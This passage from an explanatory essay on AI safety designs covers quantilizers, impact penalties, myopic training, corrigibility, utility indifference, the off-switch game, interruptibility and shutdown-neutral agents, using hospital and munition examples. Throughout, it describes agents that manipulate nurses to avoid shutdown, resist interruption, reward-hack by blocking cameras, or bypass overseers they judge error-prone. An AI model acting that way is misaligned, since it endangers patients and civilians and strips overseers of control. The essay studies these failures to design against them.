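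Drexler applies the idea to medical research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that it makes no sense to treat cancer research as a single task. It consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, comparing proposals and allocating money, and different systems could do each of these under the supervision that medical law already requires.

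He expects armies to give AI direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance. He sees little reason to do so for high-level strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and senior leaders usually have time to choose. A sequence of strikes against air defences is a harder case, because it involves choices a commander should make, but some of them may have to be made within minutes.

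A hospital could split its follow-up agent into separate services in the same way. One would read the patient's wearable device, another would grade her symptoms and a third would book appointments, while a fixed rule would determine when to call a nurse. No service would be scored on her whole recovery, so none would score higher by keeping her away from the nurse. But the hospital would have to decide in advance what each service passes to the others. If nobody thought to send medication changes to the symptom grader, it might treat a drug's side effect as a new illness. A single agent with the whole record might notice the connection.

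Drexler concedes that a world with comprehensive AI services could easily build a general agent, since building one is also a service. He hopes equally capable security services would limit the danger. He argues that designers can readily prevent advanced systems from colluding, partly by having diverse systems compete and check one another.

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had separate, bounded tasks, but hundreds of them still joined a common project. Nearly all of those agents ran on the same model, so they lacked the diversity that Drexler recommends. The attack is therefore better evidence against dividing work among copies of one general agent than against dividing it among different, narrower systems.

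### Goals that a system can finish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed keeping the general agent but giving it smaller goals. The entry *Task-directed AGI* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more.) The alternative is a system that pursues long-term goals on its own, which *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) associates with "long-term strategic planning" and self-directed, open-ended operation.

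A deadline is not enough to limit a goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. It tests the definition on the enchanted broomstick in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This goal has a place, a deadline and a maximum score, but the broomstick, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips, can never be completely certain that it has finished. If another bucket raises the probability of success from 0.990 to 0.991, the broomstick keeps pouring and eventually floods the workshop.

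The proposed fix is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can then fill the cauldron and stop, but the rule doesn't require it to stop, because flooding the workshop also scores above 0.95.

Suppose a follow-up agent has to get a patient to her check-up by 10 March. One reminder gives a 90% chance that she attends, two give 96%, and daily calls to her and her sister give 99%. An agent that maximises the chance makes the daily calls. An agent that only has to reach 95% can send two reminders, but it could still make the calls, because they also meet the threshold. A threshold removes the agent's reason to do too much but doesn't prevent it from doing so, so it has to be combined with other designs.

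Even a well-chosen task does not limit everything inside the system that performs it. Arbital points out that some internal process might still try to maximize memory efficiency. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, adds that gaining material and cognitive power is so often useful that designers would have to prevent it "all over the place".

In a discussion attached to Arbital's entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that such a system needs people for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He preferred a system that predicts the instruction a person would give and usually acts on the prediction without asking. Yudkowsky replied that predicting everything people care about is probably much harder than carrying out one modest order without needless side effects.

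For the follow-up agent, Christiano's objection is mostly about staff time. "Keep this patient well" is not a task in Arbital's sense, so someone has to divide it into check-ups, prescriptions and wound inspections with end dates. A hospital could reuse the same list for most patients after a common operation. Unusual patients would need more of a clinician's time, and a predicted instruction is also most likely to be wrong for them.

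Limited tasks have another disadvantage in military use. Arbital notes that a system is a continuing temptation to its users if it does whatever they order. An agent with no aims of its own would carry out an unlawful plan as readily as a lawful one.

### Choosing from what people might have done

A system that searches for the single best action can find one that scores well only because the score left something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. The paper it announces, by MIRI's Jessica Taylor, proposes a quantilizer, which chooses at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the best one.

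The design starts with a base distribution B, which gives the probability of each action under some source that people trust, such as experienced nurses. The system ranks the actions by its own score. It then keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability under B, and picks from that fraction in proportion to B. Ignoring an action that falls exactly on the boundary, the probability Q(a) of picking action a is:

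Q(a) = B(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under B. If c(a) is the harm an action does, in any units as long as it is never negative, then:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a) = E_B[c] / q

The expected harm is at most the base harm divided by q, even if nobody has worked out which actions are harmful.

If one in 10,000 of a nurse's messages discourages a patient from reporting a fever, and each such message counts as 1 unit of harm, the base harm is 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01, or one such message in a hundred. In the worst case, these messages score highest, because patients who report no fever look healthy. All of them then land in the top 1%, and the agent sends them a hundred times as often as a nurse would, whereas an agent that maximised the score would send nothing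 else.

As q shrinks, the agent gets better at whatever the score measures, but the guarantee gets weaker. At q = 0.001 the bound is 0.1. At q = 0.0001 it is 1, which gives no protection because every message could be harmful. At q = 1 the agent just imitates the nurses.

The guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution. If nurses' messages are safe only because nurses know things the agent doesn't, copying their wording in the wrong situation may be unsafe. The base distribution also limits what the agent can achieve, since the agent will never choose an action that no nurse would have taken.

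MIRI also notes that quantilizing limits risk less well when an agent makes repeated choices. Suppose a patient comes to serious harm only if three messages in a row are misleading, and each is misleading 1% of the time under the base distribution, independently of the others. The base risk is then one in a million. If the agent picks each message with q = 0.1, the chance that each is misleading could rise tenfold, to 10%, and the risk of serious harm could rise a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. Quantilizing over whole conversations would limit the increase in risk to tenfold, but it requires a trusted distribution of whole conversations.

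In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey studied when the method is worth using. According to the abstract, quantilization has better guarantees than the alternatives if the demonstrations are good enough and the score overestimates real performance. If the score underestimates performance, either plain imitation or plain optimisation does better.

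A writer for the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research group, said in a reply to readers that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Developers can approximate one without special training by drawing 100 candidate messages from a model that imitates nurses and sending the one that scores best. No message is then more than 100 times as likely to be sent as it would be if the model sent a single draw, so the same bound applies with q = 0.01. This is practical, but the bound is relative to the imitating model, which may be worse than the nurses.

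The method is poorly suited to strike planning because the base harm is much higher. If officers' plans have a 2% chance of hitting a protected building, the system's plans could have up to a 20% chance at q = 0.1.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also penalize a system for changing things that its task doesn't require it to change. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) described the difficulty of avoiding unintended consequences from an imperfect objective as one of two major technical obstacles in alignment. It is hard to define "change" without listing every specific case, such as a robot breaking a vase.

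Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), measure it by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue, and penalise each action for changing how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after that action, and Q_i(s, ∅) is the total it could earn after doing nothing. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes the agent for gaining ability to earn reward on the auxiliary goals as well as for losing it. Turner also led the work on the theorem about power, and the penalty discourages the agent from acquiring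 power in the way the theorem describes.

Suppose a booking agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Booking through the normal system leaves both at 10 and earns a reward of 0.8. Getting administrator access first earns 0.9 but raises the auxiliary values to 14 and 16. This is a total change of 10, which is divided by the original total of 20 to give 0.5, then multiplied by λ to give the penalty. With λ = 1, getting access scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent books normally. With λ = 0.1, it scores 0.85, so the agent gets access. Designers have to find a λ large enough to prevent the second result but small enough to let the agent do its job.

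The researchers tested the penalty in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box stood between the agent and its goal, and the shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. An ordinary agent took that route, but the penalised agent took one that left the box movable, even though its auxiliary goals were random and nobody had specified that boxes matter.

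A surgical robot's task is to make an irreversible change. If the auxiliary goals cover the state of the patient's body, the robot incurs a large penalty for removing a diseased gallbladder, much like the penalty for pushing the box into the corner. If they cover only what the robot can do with its arms, it may incur no penalty for removing a healthy organ.

The problem is even worse for a munition, which destroys itself when it dives. Every auxiliary value that depends on its own actions then falls to zero, so the fraction in the formula becomes 1 and the penalty is the same whether it dives on a radar or a school. A large λ would stop it from ever striking, and a small one would not steer it away from the school.

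"Low impact" can still be meaningful in these cases if designers compare an action with the intended operation instead of with doing nothing. If the surgeon plans to remove the gallbladder, the system would be penalized for cutting a bile duct but not for the removal itself. Likewise, if the commander plans to destroy the radar, the penalty would be for damaging the power line that supplies the clinic. In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky describes a similar aim of avoiding needless effects and reporting any large ones so that a person can check them. But someone then has to specify which effects the plan includes, and the random auxiliary goals were appealing because they made this unnecessary.

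### Training for the next step only

Myopic training scores each step by itself and gives no credit for what the step makes possible later. With this training, the drone in Hamilton's story would gain nothing by destroying the tower.

A system rewarded only for immediate results gets no reward for useful steps whose benefits come later, such as asking a patient about her allergies. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this in *MONA* (2025) by having an overseer judge how promising each step looks for the long run. The agent learns to take steps that the overseer approves of now, and gets no further reward if a step later raises its score in a way the overseer did not foresee.

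In one test of the myopic method, a simulated agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the session when it detected the box there. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera with one box and push in others for extra reward. With the myopic method, the agent pushed in one box as intended, without anyone adding a rule about cameras. Blocking the camera is a small-scale version of what the drone did in the story, but it happened in an actual experiment.

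The method leaves the agent with little more foresight than its overseer has. It also doesn't prevent the agent from using tricks that raise its reward within a single step. If a nurse grades each note the follow-up agent writes but can't see the patient's temperature, the agent may get a better grade for writing "slightly warm" than for reporting the temperature accurately. Giving the nurse the thermometer reading would help more than further shortening the agent's planning horizon.

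Scoring a system on short-term results doesn't guarantee that its aims will be short-term either. Pre-training scores a language model on how well it predicts the next piece of text, which is about the shortest possible horizon. But the text comes from people who make long-term plans, and a model can reproduce their planning. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could play the part of an agent after training only on prediction.

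### Prediction without action

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of AI as a tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One builds theories to explain the data it receives, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so if two theories fit the evidence, the answer should reflect both. The system would try to explain people's statements rather than imitate them. For example, it would learn that a patient said she felt fine, and separately estimate whether she was fine.

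Karnofsky relied on programmers to keep his tool safe by leaving out the instruction to act. Bengio and colleagues worry that training on human text and human approval can itself produce goals, so they instead want to change what the model learns from the start. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the approach. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test a finished system, so it is not yet evidence that a predictor trained this way would be both free of goals and good enough to compete with agents.

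Even a perfect predictor becomes part of an agent once a program acts on its answers. A hospital could write a short program that lists possible messages to a patient, uses the predictor to estimate how likely she is to complete her recovery without a transfer after each one, and sends the message with the highest probability. If a message that discourages her from mentioning a fever makes a transfer least likely, an accurate predictor will give it the highest probability, and the program will send it. People can play the same role as the program. Gwern observes that even Google Maps changes the traffic, because so many drivers follow its directions.

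I don't think this objection is fatal, because people can read the restored agent's goal. In the hospital's program, as in the Harpy, the goal is a line of code rather than a tendency hidden in the weights. The hospital can also use the predictor to estimate how likely each message is to conceal a symptom, and block any message whose probability exceeds a set limit. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI in a similar way, as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. The guardrail works only against harms that someone has thought to check for, and only if its estimates stay accurate for unusual actions.

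### Matching the designs to the systems

Mammogram software already has most of the limits these designs would impose. It reports without acting, performs one bounded service and deals with each exam separately. Its main weakness is that it can rely on a misleading cue and report the wrong result. None of the designs would correct this, except perhaps a better-calibrated predictor that flagged uncertain cases. A hospital should mainly avoid expanding the software's role, for example by building it into an agent that also decides which patients to call back and is scored on keeping callbacks low.

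A munition like the Harpy can't be a tool in Karnofsky's sense after launch, because it has to act when no human can respond to it. Its task is limited, though, by an area, a deadline and a stored list of targets, and it ends with a single dive. Quantilizers and impact penalties would add little to these limits. For a learned combat policy, Drexler's approach is more useful than short-horizon training, since a policy that ignored the next ten seconds would lose the fight. The policy could fly the aircraft while a separate system, whose objective doesn't depend on the fight's score, controlled the release of weapons.

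The follow-up agent benefits from combining the widest range of these designs. Giving it tasks with end dates, having a nurse grade its notes against thermometer readings, and drawing its messages from a model of good nursing practice would each remove some of its incentive to hide a fever. A penalty for acquiring new access would hardly interfere with its work, because it seldom needs any. These measures would mainly take staff time, and the hospital would have to check that the agent still saved more time than it used.

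The strike-planning agent should remain a tool, and its developers should score plans by their likely results if flown, not by whether the commander accepts them. A separate predictor could search each summary for omissions. The main threat to this arrangement is the pressure Gwern describes. At a thousand targets a day, people would need more than 83 hours to think about each one for five minutes, so a planner meant only to advise could end up deciding most of the strikes.

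## Designs that make a system accept being stopped or corrected

If a system picks up an unwanted aim, its operators can limit the damage as long as they can stop and fix it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and stay correctable as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

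Mammogram software needs no special design to accept being stopped, because nothing it computes can keep a radiologist from closing the program. Soares and colleagues agree that engineers can easily build simple systems that shut down at the press of a button. Shutdown is harder to ensure when a system can disable the shutdown code, block the button, persuade people not to press it or build new agents that have no button. A follow-up agent that writes notes for nurses already has some ability to persuade them.

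### Why a button is not enough

Suppose a follow-up agent gets 10 points for seeing a patient through to recovery, and there is a 30% chance that a nurse will switch it off first. For 1 point of effort, it can write reassuring notes so that she never does, or alarming ones so that she certainly does. Its designers can choose how many points it gets for shutting down when she presses the button. With these invented numbers, its average scores are:

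| Points for shutting down | Leaves the nurse alone | Prevents the press | Provokes the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |

The agent scores highest by reassuring the nurse if it gets no points for shutting down, and by alarming her if it gets 20. Soares and colleagues prove that the first failure occurs in general when the reward for shutting down is too low, and the second when it is too high. They also warn that a system that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it.

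A reward of 10 works here only while the recovery is also worth 10. If the agent learns that this recovery is worth 15, it averages 13.5 by leaving the nurse alone and 14 by preventing the nurse from pressing the button.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends the opposite design, a system whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped control, it would shut itself down, which would also alert people to its dangerous abilities. Goldstein considers the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do. Even so, a medical follow-up agent that found its off-switch would shut down and leave its patients without follow-up.

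### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, proposed adjusting the reward for shutting down so that it always matches what the system would otherwise expect to earn. The designers start with two scoring functions, U_N for the normal task and U_S for shutting down properly, and combine them:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody presses it

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

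E is the expected value given what the agent has done so far. If the agent expects 10 points from its task and 3 from a proper shutdown, f is 7, so it expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If the task becomes worth 15, f rises to 12. The agent therefore won't give up any task score to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the agent can't change f, so it does whatever scores best under U_S, which is to shut down.

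Soares and colleagues show that, until someone presses the button, this agent acts exactly as if it believed nobody ever would. As a result, it won't use any resources to keep the button working. If the follow-up agent writes a small program to send reminders and can save a second by leaving out the stop function, it will do so. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch as one aim of this research, which the 2015 formula doesn't achieve.

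The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". In the paper's example, it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected score is 10. A follow-up agent could do something similar by arranging for a nurse to switch it off whenever a patient gets worse, so that its expected score depends only on the patients who did well.

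Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second defect. They found the first harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, since the agent would then have a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalties didn't cover.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the system an incentive to keep its off switch working. The robot tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure what she values. It can act without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide. If she is rational, she blocks the action only when it would be bad for her. Asking therefore never lowers the value the robot expects to achieve for her, and raises it if the robot is at all unsure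 whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the follow-up agent is considering a message that tells a patient to restart a medicine. It estimates an 80% chance that the message is worth +10 to the patient and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. If the agent sends the message without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it first asks a nurse who is always right, she blocks the message if it is harmful, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

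Now suppose the nurse errs at rate e in either direction. She lets a good message through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the value of asking her is:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If she errs more often than that, an agent whose only goal is the patient's good does better by bypassing her.

The threshold also depends on how sure the agent is. If it assigns a 99% probability to the message being good, sending it without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so asking is better only if the nurse is right more than about 98% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car already has the right destination and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off-switch would be irresponsible.

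The paper's model of human error is more favorable to the person's judgment than a fixed error rate, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the person allows an action worth U is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. With β = 10, the nurse would block the good message 27% of the time but let the bad one through only 12% of the time, and asking her would be worth about 5.4.

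Designers can't just make the agent as unsure as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want can't propose anything useful. In the model, the person's decision is also the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

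*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent with private information may resist being stopped even when the person is rational and shares its aims. If the agent has seen a blood test that the nurse hasn't, some of her refusals will look like mistakes to it. The paper also finds that basic measures to share information, such as showing her the test, can sometimes make the agent less likely to defer to her.

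### When the system's beliefs are wrong

All of this assumes that the agent considers the truth possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if it doesn't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer's mistake makes the robot calculate the action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

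The person can order a shutdown to tell the robot that θ is 1. A correct robot then calculates that the action would be worth −50 and stops, but the faulty robot calculates a value of 54 and goes ahead. It uses the order as information about θ, but no value of θ would make it stop. Such cases make up 5% of the total and lower the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the game can yield at best.

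Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction while learning what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

One reply is to test the agent's model before trusting it. Under a proposal that Carey discusses, the agent follows orders for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts them, and defers permanently if the predictions are poor. This catches some errors, but if the model treats two different actions as the same one, it can predict every order perfectly and the agent can still carry out the wrong action afterwards. *Human Control* (2023) instead proves that such agents shut down properly under certain conditions, including that people never request an unneeded shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed.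 Both conditions will often fail on busy wards and battlefields.

Carey prefers a small module that makes the system stop on command even if the rest of the software is full of mistakes. In his example, people can then average 0.9 points instead of losing. The faulty robot may still avoid any place where the command could reach it, so he also wants it to have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks a system based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) could probably meet these requirements. The two approaches complement each other because the module handles errors in the agent's beliefs, while the agent's uncertainty about what people want gives it less reason to get around the module.

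### Training that ignores interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped if it is interrupted during training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the job, a box outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors. A follow-up agent might similarly learn to avoid talking about medicines if nurses kept interrupting it when it did.

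Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. An agent that learns by trial and error keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much it will earn by taking action a in situation s. After earning r and arriving in situation s′, an algorithm called Q-learning updates the estimate:

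Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the speed of learning, γ is the discount on later rewards, and "max" picks the best action available in s′. The Sarsa algorithm instead uses the action the agent takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an operator forces the agent to stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning still gives the situation a value of 10, while Sarsa gives it a value of 0 and learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too if its update uses an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy.

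Orseau and Armstrong report proofs but no experiments. The proofs require that the agent can keep exploring, so interruptions can't succeed every time at first. They left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without using a table of estimates. This question matters now because developers commonly train language models with these methods.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a standard test. In the recent version described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a tile on the direct route has a 50% chance of freezing the agent. If the agent isn't frozen, it earns 42 points by the direct route, or 38 if it first detours to press a button that disables the tile. If a frozen agent earns nothing, the direct route averages 21 points, so an agent that learns from its total score will learn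 to press the button. The interruption in this test holds the agent in place, whereas the guarantee for Q-learning relies on replacing the agent's action.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) argues that an agent can learn to avoid interruptions even if its learning is paused during them. If the agent happens to lock a door, its trials may last longer and bring more reward, even if it knows nothing about the stop button or the person on the other side. The paper proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation in which it seems to keep receiving reward. A hospital using this design would have to make sure that conversations invented in the simulation didn't end up in the agent's patient record.

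### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley blames the difficulty on agents' preferences between running for longer and stopping sooner. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out his theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably act to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time.

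Having no preference differs from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between running for two days and running for five will choose five if someone adds a coin to that option. An agent with no preference between them will still have none after the coin is added, much as a small pay rise doesn't settle a choice between two very different careers. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

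During training, the reward shrinks each time the agent chooses the same length again, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. Its "neutrality" score is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability of ending up with length l. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Its "usefulness" score is how much of the available reward it collects, given the length it has.

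The first agents, in simple gridworlds, learned to be both neutral and useful. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more capable learners and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their gridworld agents were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm. They also tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. According to the paper's summary, the training roughly halved the average probability of paying. Qwen's fell to 0.30 from 0.62, and Llama's to 0.23 from 0.42.

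This is the most direct experimental support for any of the designs here, and it shows that the training carries over to cases the models weren't trained on. But a 30% chance of interfering with a shutdown is still far too high for a hospital, and nobody has shown the same effect in an agent that works for weeks with real tools.

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes agents less productive. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button to extend the game and collect 10. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5 coins, but still gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues know their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss would matter less for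 a follow-up agent, since the hospital can decide how long each patient's care should last instead of leaving that choice to the agent.

Thorstad also doubts that such drastic training is necessary. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to, either because it respects the request or because the request is evidence that something is wrong. This fits the behavior of the language models that stopped resisting shutdown when researchers told them shutdown took priority. But the off-switch game also relies on treating the request as evidence, and Carey's faulty robot received such a request and carried on.

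### Stopping safely

The off-switch game assigns a value of 0 to being switched off, which is reasonable for a robot on a workbench. But a surgical robot that stops while an artery is open could kill the patient. Suppose stopping there is worth −30, and the rest of the operation is again worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Continuing is always the better choice, since even −20 is better than −30. Leaving the decision to someone who errs at rate e is worth 4 − 34e, which for any error rate above zero is less than the 4 expected from continuing without asking. With these numbers, a robot built on the off-switch game would have good reason to ignore its off switch.

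A better stop procedure raises the value of deferring. Suppose the stop command makes the robot hold its clamp, keep its instruments still and call a surgeon, and that this loses 1 point. The value of deferring is then 7.8 − 12.6e, so deferring is worthwhile if the person errs less than about 30% of the time. Orseau and Armstrong's framework allows for this, because an interruption can trigger any policy the designers choose, such as stepping back from a cliff. They left open how to handle scheduled interruptions, where the agent should prepare in advance, as a robot would before one surgeon hands over to another.

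What a surgical robot should do when stopped depends on the stage of the operation. Before the first cut, it can withdraw, but halfway through it may have to keep pressure on a vessel for several minutes. Soares and colleagues raise the same difficulty about an agent in charge of a building site, where halting the machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each stage and test whether the robot can reach it, including during a power cut.

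A munition that loses its radio link receives no command, whether its commander is content with the attack or trying to call it off. If the enemy is jamming every signal, the silence carries no information about what the commander wants. It is like the bolt of lightning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast with a person deliberately pressing the off switch. But a new reason to call off the attack becomes more likely as time passes. If each minute brings a 2% chance of one, the chance that one has arisen is 2% after one minute and about 18% after ten.

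This favours an authorisation that expires. The munition could continue its attack if it loses contact in its last seconds of flight. If it loses contact earlier, it could circle and wait for the link to return, and if time runs out, ditch in an area the commander chose before launch. The drawback is that an enemy with a good jammer can defeat the weapon. A commander who finds that unacceptable can program it to attack when it loses contact, but has to accept before launch that nobody will be able to recall it after that.

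### Which operator to obey

An enemy who seizes the stop command will use it when the system is most valuable to its owners. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent gains nothing by deferring to a person who is, on average, more likely to press the off switch the better the agent's action is. An agent that reasoned on this basis would ignore a stop command it thought came from the enemy. But a commander who calls off a strike for reasons the agent can't see may look much like an enemy to the agent, so it could also ignore a genuine order.

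It is safer if the agent doesn't judge whether a command is genuine. Orseau and Armstrong want a system to be interruptible only in ways its designers specify, for example by a digitally signed message. A small module of the kind Carey favours could check the signature and trigger the fallback, whatever the agent believed about the sender. Armies could also demand stronger proof for a new target than for a stop, because a forged stop usually ends a mission, while a forged target can get anyone killed. Missile defence is an exception, since a forged stop there could let the missiles through. A signature doesn't help if the enemy has captured the officer who holds the key.

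Clinicians and hospitals are both entitled to give the agent orders, and those orders can also conflict. A surgeon might tell the follow-up agent to keep monitoring a patient with a rising temperature while the hospital orders every copy of the agent off because of a software fault. If the agent obeys the hospital at once, nobody is watching the patient, but if it obeys the surgeon, a faulty system keeps giving advice. Soares and colleagues' definition refers only to "the programmers", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second person to future work.

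The hospital could resolve this case with a fallback in which the agent stops giving advice, passes the patient's readings to a named nurse and shuts down once she accepts them. Ranking the hospital above the surgeon wouldn't settle every case, though. If the surgeon tells the agent to stop messaging a distressed patient, but the hospital wants the messages to continue because it is behind on its follow-up targets, the surgeon should prevail. The hospital would have to set a fixed rule in advance for who controls each function. Otherwise the agent has to choose whom to obey, and an agent rewarded for completed recoveries would score higher by obeying whoever lets it continue.

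## Human control and whether people can exercise it

A stop command is useful only if someone notices a problem and gives it in time. Hospitals and armies often describe this person's role by its place in the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out.

### In, on and out of the loop

Wood (2026) gives the usual military definitions. A person is in the loop if they have a direct role in the system's decisions. A person is on the loop if the system can act without them but they can override it at any time. If nobody can guide or override the system after launch, people are out of the loop.

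A radiologist who must sign off on each reading is in the loop, and so is a commander who approves the planning agent's strikes. A nurse who watches the follow-up agent's conversations and can take one over is on the loop. A crew is out of the loop once it has launched a Harpy.

Whether a person is in or out of the loop is a poor guide to how much control people have. An officer who approves a thousand targets a day is in the loop even if he spends four seconds on each and sees only the agent's summary. The Harpy's crew are out of the loop, but people have already decided where it will search and which radars it can attack.

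In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen discusses Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Its operators switch it on, set limits on the speed and approach angle of the objects it can engage, and can disable it while it runs. The gun will destroy a friendly target that fits those limits. A supervisor might have only seconds to recognise the mistake, so the limits probably matter more than the ability to disable the gun. Drawing on work by the engineer Mary Cummings, Schraagen argues that operators with too much information and too little time are more likely to make mistakes than people who program a guided missile's target in advance.

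### What makes control meaningful

Meaningful human control is human influence over a system's actions that is informed, timely and sufficient for responsibility. According to Wood, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when calling for limits on autonomous weapons, but the group at first explained it only in passing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to analyse the concept properly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

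Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that they should go out and help a person in the street, yet be unable to leave the house. Their behaviour comes from their own mind but doesn't respond to their reasons. Applied to people and machines acting together, the theory gives two conditions for human control, called tracking and tracing.

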